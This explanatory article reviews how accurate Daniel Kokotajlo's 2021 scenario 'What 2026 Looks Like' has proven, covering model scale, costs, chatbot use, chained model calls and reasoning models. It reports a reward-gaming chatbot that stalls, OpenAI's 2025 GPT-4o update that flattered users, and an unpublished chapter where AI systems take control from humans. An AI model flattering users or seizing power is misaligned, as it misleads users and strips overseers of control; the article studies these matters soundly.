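# Chatbots, language models and agents in Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like"

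## How the scenario was written and how it can be judged

*What 2026 Looks Like* is a year-by-year story of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2022 to 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo published it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI and its risks. He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies the worst possible outcomes of advanced technology. He later worked at OpenAI, and in 2025 he was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a similar but longer scenario.

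The scenario is known mainly for how early it appeared, almost sixteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people outside the field had then used a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write text as well). The technical part of the scenario begins with larger models and moves on to chatbots, then to programs that combine many calls to a model, and finally to assistants that carry out tasks for their users. Much of the rest concerns propaganda, censorship and an internet split into political territories.

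### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo wrote the text for a Vignettes Workshop, whose participants wrote short, concrete stories about the future of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took everything in the first as given, and continued year by year. He aimed for the most realistic course of events he could manage at that level of detail, but he did not claim that the events would happen, and he expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. Several times he found a step implausible but kept it because he could think of nothing better.

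Nobody should read such a story as a single prediction, because many statements that are each likely to be true can be unlikely to all be true. If a story contains 35 independent statements, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about one in forty. In practice the statements depend on each other, which raises the odds that all of them come true but also means that one early mistake can make later statements wrong. The chapter on 2026 is strictly a forecast for a world in which 2022 to 2025 went as written.

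Forecasters more often attach a probability and a date to one event at a time. Kokotajlo had several reasons for writing a detailed story instead. Most stories about the future start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, but real events don't unfold that way. Most serious discussion used abstractions such as "multipolar takeoff", and he thought people talked past each other with them. He admired the "tales of doom" by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano but missed dates, durations and numbers in them. Above all, he thought that writing out a possibility in detail changes how plausible it looks. He told Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, that sometimes each step turns out to make sense, and sometimes "you can't fix the plot holes". The story led him, for example, to ask what chatbots would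 come to say about their own feelings and their place in the world, a question he said he would never have asked otherwise. He regards stories as a complement to probability forecasts and encourages people to make both.

Kokotajlo worked mostly from public material. He extended trends in the size and cost of models, drawing on work by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and asked what the obvious next step would be once each technology existed. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

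### What existed in August 2021

The scenario's starting point was GPT-3, a neural network that OpenAI introduced in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a network's size. OpenAI set them by having the network repeatedly predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words from websites and books. This first and largest stage of training, which uses general data, is called pretraining. For GPT-3 it took about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run up to 2024 was 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, roughly 160 times as much.

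GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it, so it might respond to a plain question with more questions, as if continuing a list. It could write a passable news article from a headline and translate a sentence after being shown a few examples. It could also answer trivia questions, do simple arithmetic and write short pieces of computer code. But it handled only text, took in about 1,500 words at a time, could not look anything up and made false statements as fluently as true ones. Developers used it through a paid OpenAI service with a waiting list.

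Three ways of going further were already familiar to researchers. Fine-tuning is additional training that fits a pretrained model to a use, such as conversation. A multimodal model learns from images, video or sound as well as text. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, with no examples to copy, and its best-known products were programs that beat the strongest human players at board games such as Go. Kokotajlo's technical storyline puts these pieces together in the following order:

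- 2022: The big AI companies have multimodal models about the size of GPT-3, fine-tune them into chatbots that are fun but erratic, and see the first programs that chain model calls together, which he called "bureaucracies".
- 2023: The largest models reach about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, amid enormous hype and a flood of apps that mostly do not work yet.
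- 2024: Nobody trains anything substantially bigger, some of the apps start to work, and models that write notes to themselves still lose the thread.
- 2025: Researchers build pretrained models into larger systems, train the whole by reinforcement learning, and reach the level of human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.
- 2026: The same technique produces assistants that do serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots.

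### The unpublished 2027 chapter

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In a December 2022 review comment under the post, he explained why he had stopped. When he wrote the story, he thought advanced AI was as likely as not to arrive by about 2029, and he expected a singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, between 2027 and 2029. In his unfinished draft of 2027, AI systems take control from humans. He found this takeover difficult and confusing to write about, and he wanted to put the earlier chapters online first.

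Kokotajlo put this on record because he thought many readers had missed it. People who expected advanced AI to be more than twenty years away were finding the story about right. He thought these two views were hard to reconcile, since the AI systems in his 2026 already have, in weak but growing form, the abilities needed to speed up AI research or seize power. He invited readers to name a crucial ability that was missing. One reader who objected expected human-level AI in the mid-2030s, but most of the long argument that followed was about whether machines could take Mercury apart fast enough to surround the sun with solar collectors.

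In the published chapters, AI has no visible effect on world economic growth even in 2026. A reader could therefore find all five years accurate without testing the unpublished part, which Kokotajlo considered most important. He said the same underlying trends drove both parts, so accuracy up to 2026 is some evidence for those trends, but much weaker evidence for the takeover he inferred from them.

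### Scoring a story

Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that his forecasts about chip factories were "insufficiently quantitative to really judge how wrong or right they were". Other parts of the text are just as vague ("The hype is building"), and some describe moods and stereotypes. Timing is also hard to judge. An AI system played Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in the scenario, and a grader could count this as a miss on the date, a hit on the event, or a sign that the whole schedule was too slow. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander wrote of the scenario "He got it all right", then immediately listed exceptions, including the early Diplomacy result. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027 and was introducing it to its readers, so he had an interest in the record of Kokotajlo, its lead author.

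The most systematic attempt so far to judge the scenario is *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which a user named Jonny posted on LessWrong on 24 February 2025. He listed everything in the chapters for 2022 to 2024 that he could reasonably treat as a prediction. He took his scales for correctness and difficulty from a report by the research firm Arb on the track records of famous futurists. Correctness is 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5, with 1 for what was already generally known, 2 for expert consensus, 3 for a speculative claim in line with the trend, and 5 for a prescient statement with no trend to go on. Arb called the product of the two scores "smartness".

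| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Statements | Mean correctness, from these counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The bottom row differs from the published one because Jonny's printed totals, 8 partly right and 6 wrong, do not match his yearly figures. His yearly counts give 47 of 70 possible points, while the mean correctness he reported, 1.43, would require 50. This difference is small compared with the imprecision of the scores. On either figure, more than half of the statements were right, and accuracy fell each year, as one would expect when every chapter builds on the last.

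Jonny spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. He changed several scores after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland, who did not check all of them carefully or endorse all of them. Jonny picked out a passage about fading hype and slowing chatbot growth in 2024 as among the furthest off, but a reader commenting under the post called it "completely on the money". The number of predictions is also open to dispute. When Jonny had OpenAI's o3-mini model extract them from the text, it found two that he had overlooked, one of them in a sentence containing the word "predict". He also had the model score the 2022 and 2023 chapters without web access, and its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale with a range of only two points.

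Jonny's post compares Kokotajlo with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, using the Arb report's figures for Asimov. Kokotajlo's mean correctness was 1.43 and his mean smartness 3.37, against 0.82 and 2.50 for Asimov. Jonny called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average. A bold statement can get a higher smartness score than a more accurate one, since a half-right statement of difficulty 5 earns five points and a fully right statement of difficulty 2 earns four. The difficulty of a 2021 forecast is also hard to judge in 2025, when much of what it describes has become ordinary.

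Kokotajlo and his colleagues made their next scenario, *AI 2027*, easier to check. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they say they put a lot of effort into "concrete, falsifiable predictions". This let them calculate that progress on their quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as they had forecast. Most of the 2021 text does not allow such a calculation.

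### How unusual the forecast was

A forecast can be accurate and still be what every well-informed person expected. Thane (2025), another LessWrong user, raised this possibility in a comment to Kokotajlo. He had found "What 2026 Looks Like" startlingly prescient and AI 2027 rather ordinary, and he wondered whether the difference lay in the texts or in how much he had learned since 2021. He suggested that a small circle of specialists might have found the earlier scenario slightly boring too.

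Kokotajlo partly conceded the point. He recalled that people he knew at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had reacted along the lines of "seems about right to me". He attributed about two thirds of the difference to what Thane had learned and one third to AI 2027 being the more cautious text. He added that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to watch the right things while nobody else does and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. He was recalling reactions from about four years earlier, and his acquaintances may already have shared his views. Still, the admission goes against his own interest, since it makes his foresight look less unusual.

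The scenario can also be compared with another forecast from the time. In the post, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who later held the story's errors against his judgement to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. The next day Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, posted his own predictions for the same years in the comments. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, one was that Elon Musk would return in 2023 to the effort to develop advanced AI safely. Musk launched xAI in July 2023, and Hendrycks became its safety adviser.

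Hendrycks's list for 2023 also included an AI passing the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. GPT-4 did so that March, as Reason (2023) reported. In January, two researchers had measured its predecessor's accuracy at about 50% and said a pass could still take up to 18 months. For 2025, the list included an item on AI forecasters. In *Open Thread 419*, Alexander reported that the best AI system came ninth and another came eleventh in a forecasting contest with 2,975 mostly human entrants.

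These three items are too few to calculate a hit rate for Hendrycks. They are easier to check than most of Kokotajlo's statements, because a model either passes an exam or fails it, and the bar exam item is bolder than anything in the scenario about the chatbots of 2023. But the list does not explain how one development leads to the next, which is most of what the scenario offers. At least one other person in August 2021 expected capable language models within two years, so the more distinctive part of Kokotajlo's forecast is its account of the steps from bigger models to chatbots, then to chained calls, and then to trained agents.

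## Larger models and the chatbots made from them

The most exact numbers in the scenario are for the size and cost of language models. In the story, models stop getting bigger after 2023 because the next increase would be too expensive, so companies try to get more out of the models they already have.

### How Kokotajlo arrived at his numbers

Kokotajlo started from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who had tried to estimate when companies could afford the computing power to train an AI that would transform the economy. That date depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper, how quickly better methods reduce the amount needed, and how much companies will spend. In *What 2026 looks like*, he assumed that costs would fall and methods would improve about 50% faster than Cotra expected in the near term, and that spending would be a little below her forecast. By 2025 in his story, better methods and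 better hardware have each made training ten times cheaper than in 2020, so a run that would have cost a billion dollars costs ten million.

Some early readers thought half a trillion parameters was far too few for 2023. That is only about three times the size of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before. Kokotajlo replied that companies would have better uses for their money than size, such as collecting better data, training for longer and doing more fine-tuning, and that a larger model also costs more to run every time somebody uses it.

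A short calculation shows how much weight he put on data and training time. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) that it learns from. His largest run, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and his largest model, 5 × 10^11 parameters, therefore imply

5 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion. The model in the story is three times as large but sees more than fifty times as much data. Kokotajlo did not state this figure, and he gave the parameter count for 2023 and the computing total for 2024, but since nobody in his 2024 trains anything substantially bigger, both numbers describe roughly the same models.

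This ratio was unusual for 2021. The standard advice, from a 2020 study by OpenAI researchers, was to spend most of any extra computing power on more parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a model called Chinchilla to show that developers should train a model of a given size on much more data. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, lists this change of advice among the reasons models later shrank.

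### Forecasts and outcomes for models

Most companies no longer publish the size of their best models or the computing power used to train them, so the outcomes below are partly estimates. The estimates of computing power come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Epoch calculates computing power from hardware and training time where it can, and otherwise infers it from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

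| Chapter | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Four companies have multimodal models about the size of GPT-3 | OpenAI had trained GPT-4, which accepts images, but its public chatbot handled only text |
| 2023 | The largest models have half a trillion parameters | GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion |
| 2023 | Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a year | GPT-4 cost more than $100 million and probably took about three months |
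| 2023 | Revenue repays the cost of training within about a year | OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion |
| 2024 | Nothing substantially bigger; the largest run takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP | The largest models released by the end of the year took about 4 to 5 × 10^25 |
| 2025 | Models have trillions of parameters | The largest openly described models had 1 trillion or more |
| 2025 | Training a giant model costs a hundredth of what it did in 2020 | The fall was probably of that order, but the largest runs cost far more than before |

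Kokotajlo's computing forecast for 2024 matches Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model released by then, 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The exact match is partly luck, since the estimate is uncertain. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is better documented, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and has 405 billion parameters. By the rule above, that means about 16 trillion tokens, so the model was close to the one Kokotajlo had implied three years earlier, except that it handled only text. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, for which Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times his figure for 2024, and much of that training run probably took place in 2024.

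The parameter forecasts are harder to score, and they do not fit together well. The largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, and nobody trains anything substantially bigger in 2024, yet in 2025 they "are trillions of parameters big already". Kokotajlo noted in a footnote that the 2023 figure counts only dense parameters, which may explain the mismatch. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can be very large and still need little compute per token. The forecasts would be consistent if the 2025 figure includes mixture-of-experts models, but Kokotajlo did not say that it does.

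The verdict depends on this distinction. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts with 1.8 trillion parameters, more than three times the size he gave for 2023. Among dense models, Google's PaLM had reached 540 billion parameters by April 2022, and later developers saw little reason to go further. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same rule, less than a tenth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer than half as many parameters. Parameter count was a reasonable way to compare models in 2021, but by 2025 it was a poor guide to how much computation their training took.

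Kokotajlo also correctly predicted that companies would spend 2024 "fine-tuning and distilling" existing models. Distilling means training a small model to imitate a large one. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had about 200 billion parameters and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion. He inferred this mostly from speed and price. OpenAI charged $10 for a million tokens of GPT-4o's output, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. He warned that his figure for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two. He thought both models had probably learned from larger ones. The most important reason he gave for the smaller sizes was the rush of new users after ChatGPT, which meant companies could save money by training a smaller model for longer. In 2021, Kokotajlo had cited running costs as one of his reasons when answering readers who doubted him.

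Kokotajlo's predicted pause in growth fits 2023 and 2024 well but fits 2025 and 2026 badly. *Kimi K3*, the description of a later Moonshot model, gives 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and lists text, images and video as inputs. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, which anyone could download from November 2026, is just as large. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power used for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Not every new model used more, however. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes OpenAI's smaller run to a shift of effort into the later stages of training.

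### Costs and revenue

Training a model to a given level of performance became cheaper, but training runs became more expensive because companies spent the savings on larger ones. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, though the gain was close to zero until mid-2024. At that rate, performance per dollar would grow about sevenfold in five years, not far below Kokotajlo's factor of ten. His factor of ten for better methods looks too low. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the training methods behind "reasoning" models, which developers introduced in late 2024, alone cut the computing needed for a given level of model performance about tenfold.

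His spending forecast was the furthest off. He expected the largest training runs to cost "hundreds of millions of dollars" in 2023, but they reached that level in 2025. Their cost rose about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train. The year-long training runs he expected have not become normal. Developers who start later can use better chips and methods, and Epoch AI estimates that waiting to start is more efficient than training for longer than about nine months.

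The forecast that revenue would soon cover the cost of training was bold in 2021, when language models earned very little. Collier counts it as correct because OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $2 billion by the end of 2023, while its training costs were more than $100 million. But this holds only for the cost of the final training run, which a company could earn back and still lose money. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion during that year, according to Epoch AI.

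### Was GPT-3 obsolete by the end of 2022?

Kokotajlo's 2022 chapter opens with "GPT-3 is finally obsolete". He expected that year's models to make GPT-3 look like GPT-1, which had 117 million parameters. Around the end of 2022, readers disputed this in the comments. One suggested that GPT-3 would become obsolete in mid-2023, or whenever OpenAI released GPT-4, and that Kokotajlo should now expect slower progress. For much of 2022, the best model OpenAI sold to developers was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.

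Kokotajlo answered that there was "pretty much no reason to use original GPT-3 anymore". He added that people often attributed the abilities of its improved successor, GPT-3.5, to it, and so remembered it as better than it was. But he accepted that his forecast had been too optimistic, because he had expected models to be a little better by then than what was "actually publicly available".

OpenAI later disclosed that it had finished training GPT-4, including the version that reads images, before the end of 2022. Kokotajlo wrote about what the companies "have", so if unreleased models count, he was right about OpenAI. He was less accurate about the other three. DeepMind's Flamingo worked with images and video but was about half the size of GPT-3, and the largest language models at Google and Facebook handled only text. Ordinary users could not show a leading chatbot a picture until 2023.

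### From novelty to mass product

In the story, intellectuals consider the erratic chatbots of 2022 shallow, but people pay for them because they are fun. The day after he published it, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots were already a business, with 10 million active users in China and worldwide sales of about $2 billion a year. Analysts expected the market to grow by about 30% a year, and he added a note predicting that it would grow faster. At 30%, it would have reached about $7 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were bringing in about $30 billion a year when 2026 began. These figures cover different kinds of products, since many chatbots of 2021 were scripted customer-service programs and much of the newer revenue comes from businesses and programmers, but the gap is wide enough that his prediction still holds.

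The 2022 forecast came true a month before the year ended, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that until recently he had been "feeling mildly bad about my chatbot-centered narrative". The excitement he had described for 2023 followed, as did the articles disputing whether the models understood anything.

His 2024 chapter went wrong on demand. He expected chatbots to have won over most of the people who would ever like them, so that growth would slow. He also imagined a stereotype that would put others off, a naive loner whose only friend is a chatbot and who believes it is conscious. OpenAI's own counts of weekly ChatGPT users run as follows:

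| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |

The number of users tripled in about a year, over a period when Kokotajlo had expected it to level off, and then grew even faster. Worries about lonely or deluded users became common, especially in 2025, but did not visibly keep people away. Kokotajlo had pictured chatbots as entertainment, whose audience can run out, but most of the new users wanted help with something.

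He forecast that "hundreds of millions of people" would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. He told Collier that the true number was "already billions" and that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He was probably too hard on his own forecast. ChatGPT's 900 million users are still hundreds of millions, and adding the users of other chatbots would count many people twice. A total a little above one billion is easier to defend than several billion.

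### Help and friendship

Kokotajlo expected people in 2026 to use chatbots mostly for help, such as asking whether a cover letter sounded professional. The best evidence on this is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Aaron Chatterji and other economists at OpenAI and Harvard, who had a language model sort about a million conversations by topic without any person reading them. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of the messages. Most of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit or improve text the user had supplied, much like the cover letter request.

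He also expected most people to have a few open-ended conversations for fun, and many to start treating chatbots as friends. In the same study, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. These shares make friendship look rarer than it is. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by mid-2025, so 1.9% is more than 300 million a week. The study also excluded everyone under 18 and companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika.

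Surveys of people give higher figures than counts of messages. In a survey of about 2,000 adults that the UK AI Security Institute published in December 2025, a third had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, but only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that 12% of American teenagers had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice. These figures may overstate what Kokotajlo had in mind, because people can get advice from a chatbot without regarding it as a friend. "Many" is accurate if it means tens of millions of people, but not if it means a large share of all users.

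### Rewarding the wrong thing

Kokotajlo expected the AI systems of 2024 to misbehave in simple ways that their makers would quickly notice. In his example, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, and the chatbot learns to stall. The company sees its mistake and designs a more nuanced reward.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users found it absurdly flattering, praising bad ideas and encouraging people in their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It explained that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training a model on their ratings teaches it to agree with them.

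Much as in the story, the fault came from using a measure of user satisfaction as a proxy for quality, and it was just as obvious once the public saw it. The update had done well in automatic tests and in trials with a small group of users, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. User ratings are a poor way to detect flattery because, unlike stalling, it can please people.

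Some users also grew attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. In Kokotajlo's story, nobody objects when the company corrects the chatbot. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone at OpenAI had described the product teams as basically training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. This is one unnamed person's opinion, reported secondhand, but if it is accurate, the incentive in his example did not go away after one correction.

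### What chatbots say about their feelings

The scenario ends with a long passage on "chatbot class consciousness", Kokotajlo's play on the Marxist term for a class's awareness of its position in society. He tried to work out what chatbots would say about themselves by considering how the pressures of training would shape their answers.

Users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day. A chatbot that knows nothing about its own nature gives disappointing answers, so training discourages this ignorance, and the training data contains plenty of material on how such systems work. At first a chatbot tells the same person different things on different days, which embarrasses the company, so training comes to favour a consistent story. Political questions have a similar effect. When a chatbot offends some group and screenshots spread, the company adjusts the training until the chatbot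 reliably gives an acceptable answer.

A chatbot could be consistent by always denying that it has feelings, and Kokotajlo thought companies would try this. He expected it to fail because users would find the denial boring and often hard to believe. They would also get around it, for instance by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain. In his scenario for 2026, chatbots add a disclaimer and then talk about what hurts them, how unjust the system is and their hopes for a utopia shared with humans. The most striking excerpts go viral, which leads more people to ask the same questions.

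If Kokotajlo was right about the mechanism, training would produce the same statements about feelings whether or not a chatbot had any, so those statements are very weak evidence either way. He left open whether chatbots have feelings, and in his scenario for 2026, anyone who knows the answer is unable to convince others.

Kokotajlo told Collier that this forecast was "partly right, partly wrong". Companies did begin with flat denials, and some later moved away from them. Anthropic wrote a long constitution to shape Claude's character, and Collier said the company avoids training Claude to deny feelings in case the denial is or becomes false. xAI presents Grok as a seeker of truth, while Kokotajlo described OpenAI's approach as closer to building a tool that does what the user says, and none of these matches the aggrieved chatbot in the story.

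Collier doubted that market pressure had much to do with the change. She thought Anthropic and xAI had acted on conviction. She also thought their customers were not choosing a chatbot for its personality, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers and most people use Grok to search Twitter. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces, but he still thought the market could favour one approach whatever its makers' motives. He suggested that if OpenAI started to copy Anthropic, that would be a sign of market pressure.

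The real event closest to Kokotajlo's forecast was probably "spiralism", a quasi-mystical way of talking about spirals and awakening that some users and chatbots developed together in 2025. He saw it as one example of his prediction that people who disliked the official answers would look for different ones and share what they found. But he declined full credit, because he had not foreseen that these conversations would end up in later models' training data and strengthen the pattern in those models.

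## Chained model calls and why they were expected to be unreliable

A chatbot answers one message at a time, but many useful tasks take dozens of steps. Kokotajlo expected programmers to handle these tasks with bureaucracies, in which each call to a language model does one small task. The programmer writes the instructions for each call in ordinary language and does not need to train a new model. In *What 2026 looks like*, the bureaucracies of 2022 are not yet very useful.

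### Buying a USB stick

His example is an assistant that hears "Buy me a USB stick", searches the web, perhaps compares prices and reviews, and makes the purchase. Buying is one skill, the "smart buyer", inside a larger program that receives the request and picks the right skill for it. Another skill might build a personal website from the user's files. Kokotajlo did not spell out the individual calls, but a working version could look like this:

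| Call | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | The user's words and a list of available skills | "Smart buyer", with the order: one USB stick, no size or brand given |
| Search | The order | Search terms |
| Read (once per product) | The text of one shop page | Price, capacity, delivery time and a summary of the reviews |
| Compare | All the product summaries | The chosen product and a reason |
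| Purchase | The chosen product and the text of the checkout page | The next click or form entry, repeated until the shop confirms the order |

Ordinary code connects the calls. For instance, it sends the search terms to a search engine and copies each shop page into the next prompt. Chaining calls suited GPT-3, which could not take in much text at once, but it also means each call works only from the text it receives. Suppose a shop advertises USB sticks "from $6", and the reading call records $6 as the price of the largest one. The comparing call never receives the original page, so it will probably choose that stick as a bargain.

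Kokotajlo had described a more ambitious version five months earlier, in his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021). There he considers what developers could build with the methods of 2020 and 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a trillion times, more computing power. One example is Amp(GPT-7), an "amplified" form of an imaginary, vastly larger successor to GPT-3. It has functions that split a task into parts, do the parts and combine the results, and an agent that leaves notes for later calls, because a language model otherwise keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scenario uses the same two techniques with models only a few times the size of GPT-3, so each call is much more likely to go wrong.

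### Why long chains fail

In the 2024 chapter, Kokotajlo explains why bureaucracies still disappoint. He compares one pass through a model, which produces a single token, to a snap judgement based on a lot of experience. A pass involves about the same computation whether the question is easy or hard. Notes-to-self get around this limit, because each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote. A model that cannot multiply 37 by 24 in one pass can write down 740 for 37 × 20 and 148 for 37 × 4, then add them to get 888.

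In the story, these notes work much worse than people had hoped, even after fine-tuning. The models get "distracted", and their text drifts into gibberish. Developers can easily build something impressive, but for most tasks they cannot get it "to do OK all the time".

Simple arithmetic shows how a program can be impressive and unreliable at once. The chances of the separate steps multiply, like those of the statements in a long story, as long as the steps are independent and nothing repairs a mistake:

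| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A program that succeeds 37% of the time is good enough for a demonstration video but not for handling someone's money. The table also shows why a small improvement in a model can suddenly make an app work. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% allows chains ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

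Real chains can do better or worse than this. If a program detects and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%. But an undetected mistake stays in the notes, and later steps build on it. A model trained to continue text may also continue a bad line of thought, which makes further mistakes more likely. The wandering notes in the story show errors compounding this way.

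### Running models for longer

Kokotajlo expected progress in 2025 to come from making models "run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs", before giving an answer. He expected experts to keep inventing and testing new designs, and to work out how to train whole bureaucracies to handle unfamiliar tasks better.

Extra running time lets a program check its work, revise it or try again. If one attempt succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. Retrying only helps if the program can tell which attempt succeeded, since otherwise it has no good way to choose among the five answers.

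Kokotajlo told Collier that his notes-to-self were "basically chain of thought". That term comes from a paper Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in January 2022, less than six months after the scenario. They put a few worked examples, with the reasoning written out, before each question. On a set of school maths problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 18% to 57% without further training. The reasoning was only a few sentences long, so it had little room to stray from the problem.

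Longer chains did much worse. In spring 2023, many programmers rushed to try AutoGPT, a program that had GPT-4 set its own subtasks, search the web and keep notes on its progress. Users soon found that it got stuck in loops, strayed from the goal and rarely finished anything complicated. This was very close to what Kokotajlo had described for 2024.

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a difficult maths competition for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method, which rewarded an experimental model for correct final answers and gave it no examples of good reasoning to copy. During training, the model's written reasoning grew longer and it began to go back over its mistakes. The reasoning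 was often hard to read and mixed several languages, but the model's score on the same competition rose from 16% to 71%.

Kokotajlo's pessimism about fine-tuned notes was therefore right for long tasks during most of 2024, too strong for short maths problems, and out of date by the end of the year. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny also found the forecasts "under-optimistic on capabilities". The 2025 forecast was right about running models for longer, but the breakthrough needed only one model writing a much longer chain of notes, rather than an elaborate bureaucracy, once developers rewarded the model for the results those notes produced.

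Models also got better at answering in a single pass, which makes every step of a chain more reliable. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that OpenAI's 2026 model, working without chain of thought ("CoT"), was right at least 98% of the time on 10 of 37 sets of tasks. The earlier GPT-5.5 reached that level on only four.

### Measuring how long a task models can finish

The best-known measure of reliability on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

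P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. Both horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish much faster.

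| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes | 29 seconds |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | about 1 hour |

The GPT-5 figures, which tdko (2025) posted on LessWrong, come from an older version of the test, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The early rows still support Kokotajlo's remark about reliability in 2024. A leading model from that spring succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person four minutes, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that took a person about half a minute.

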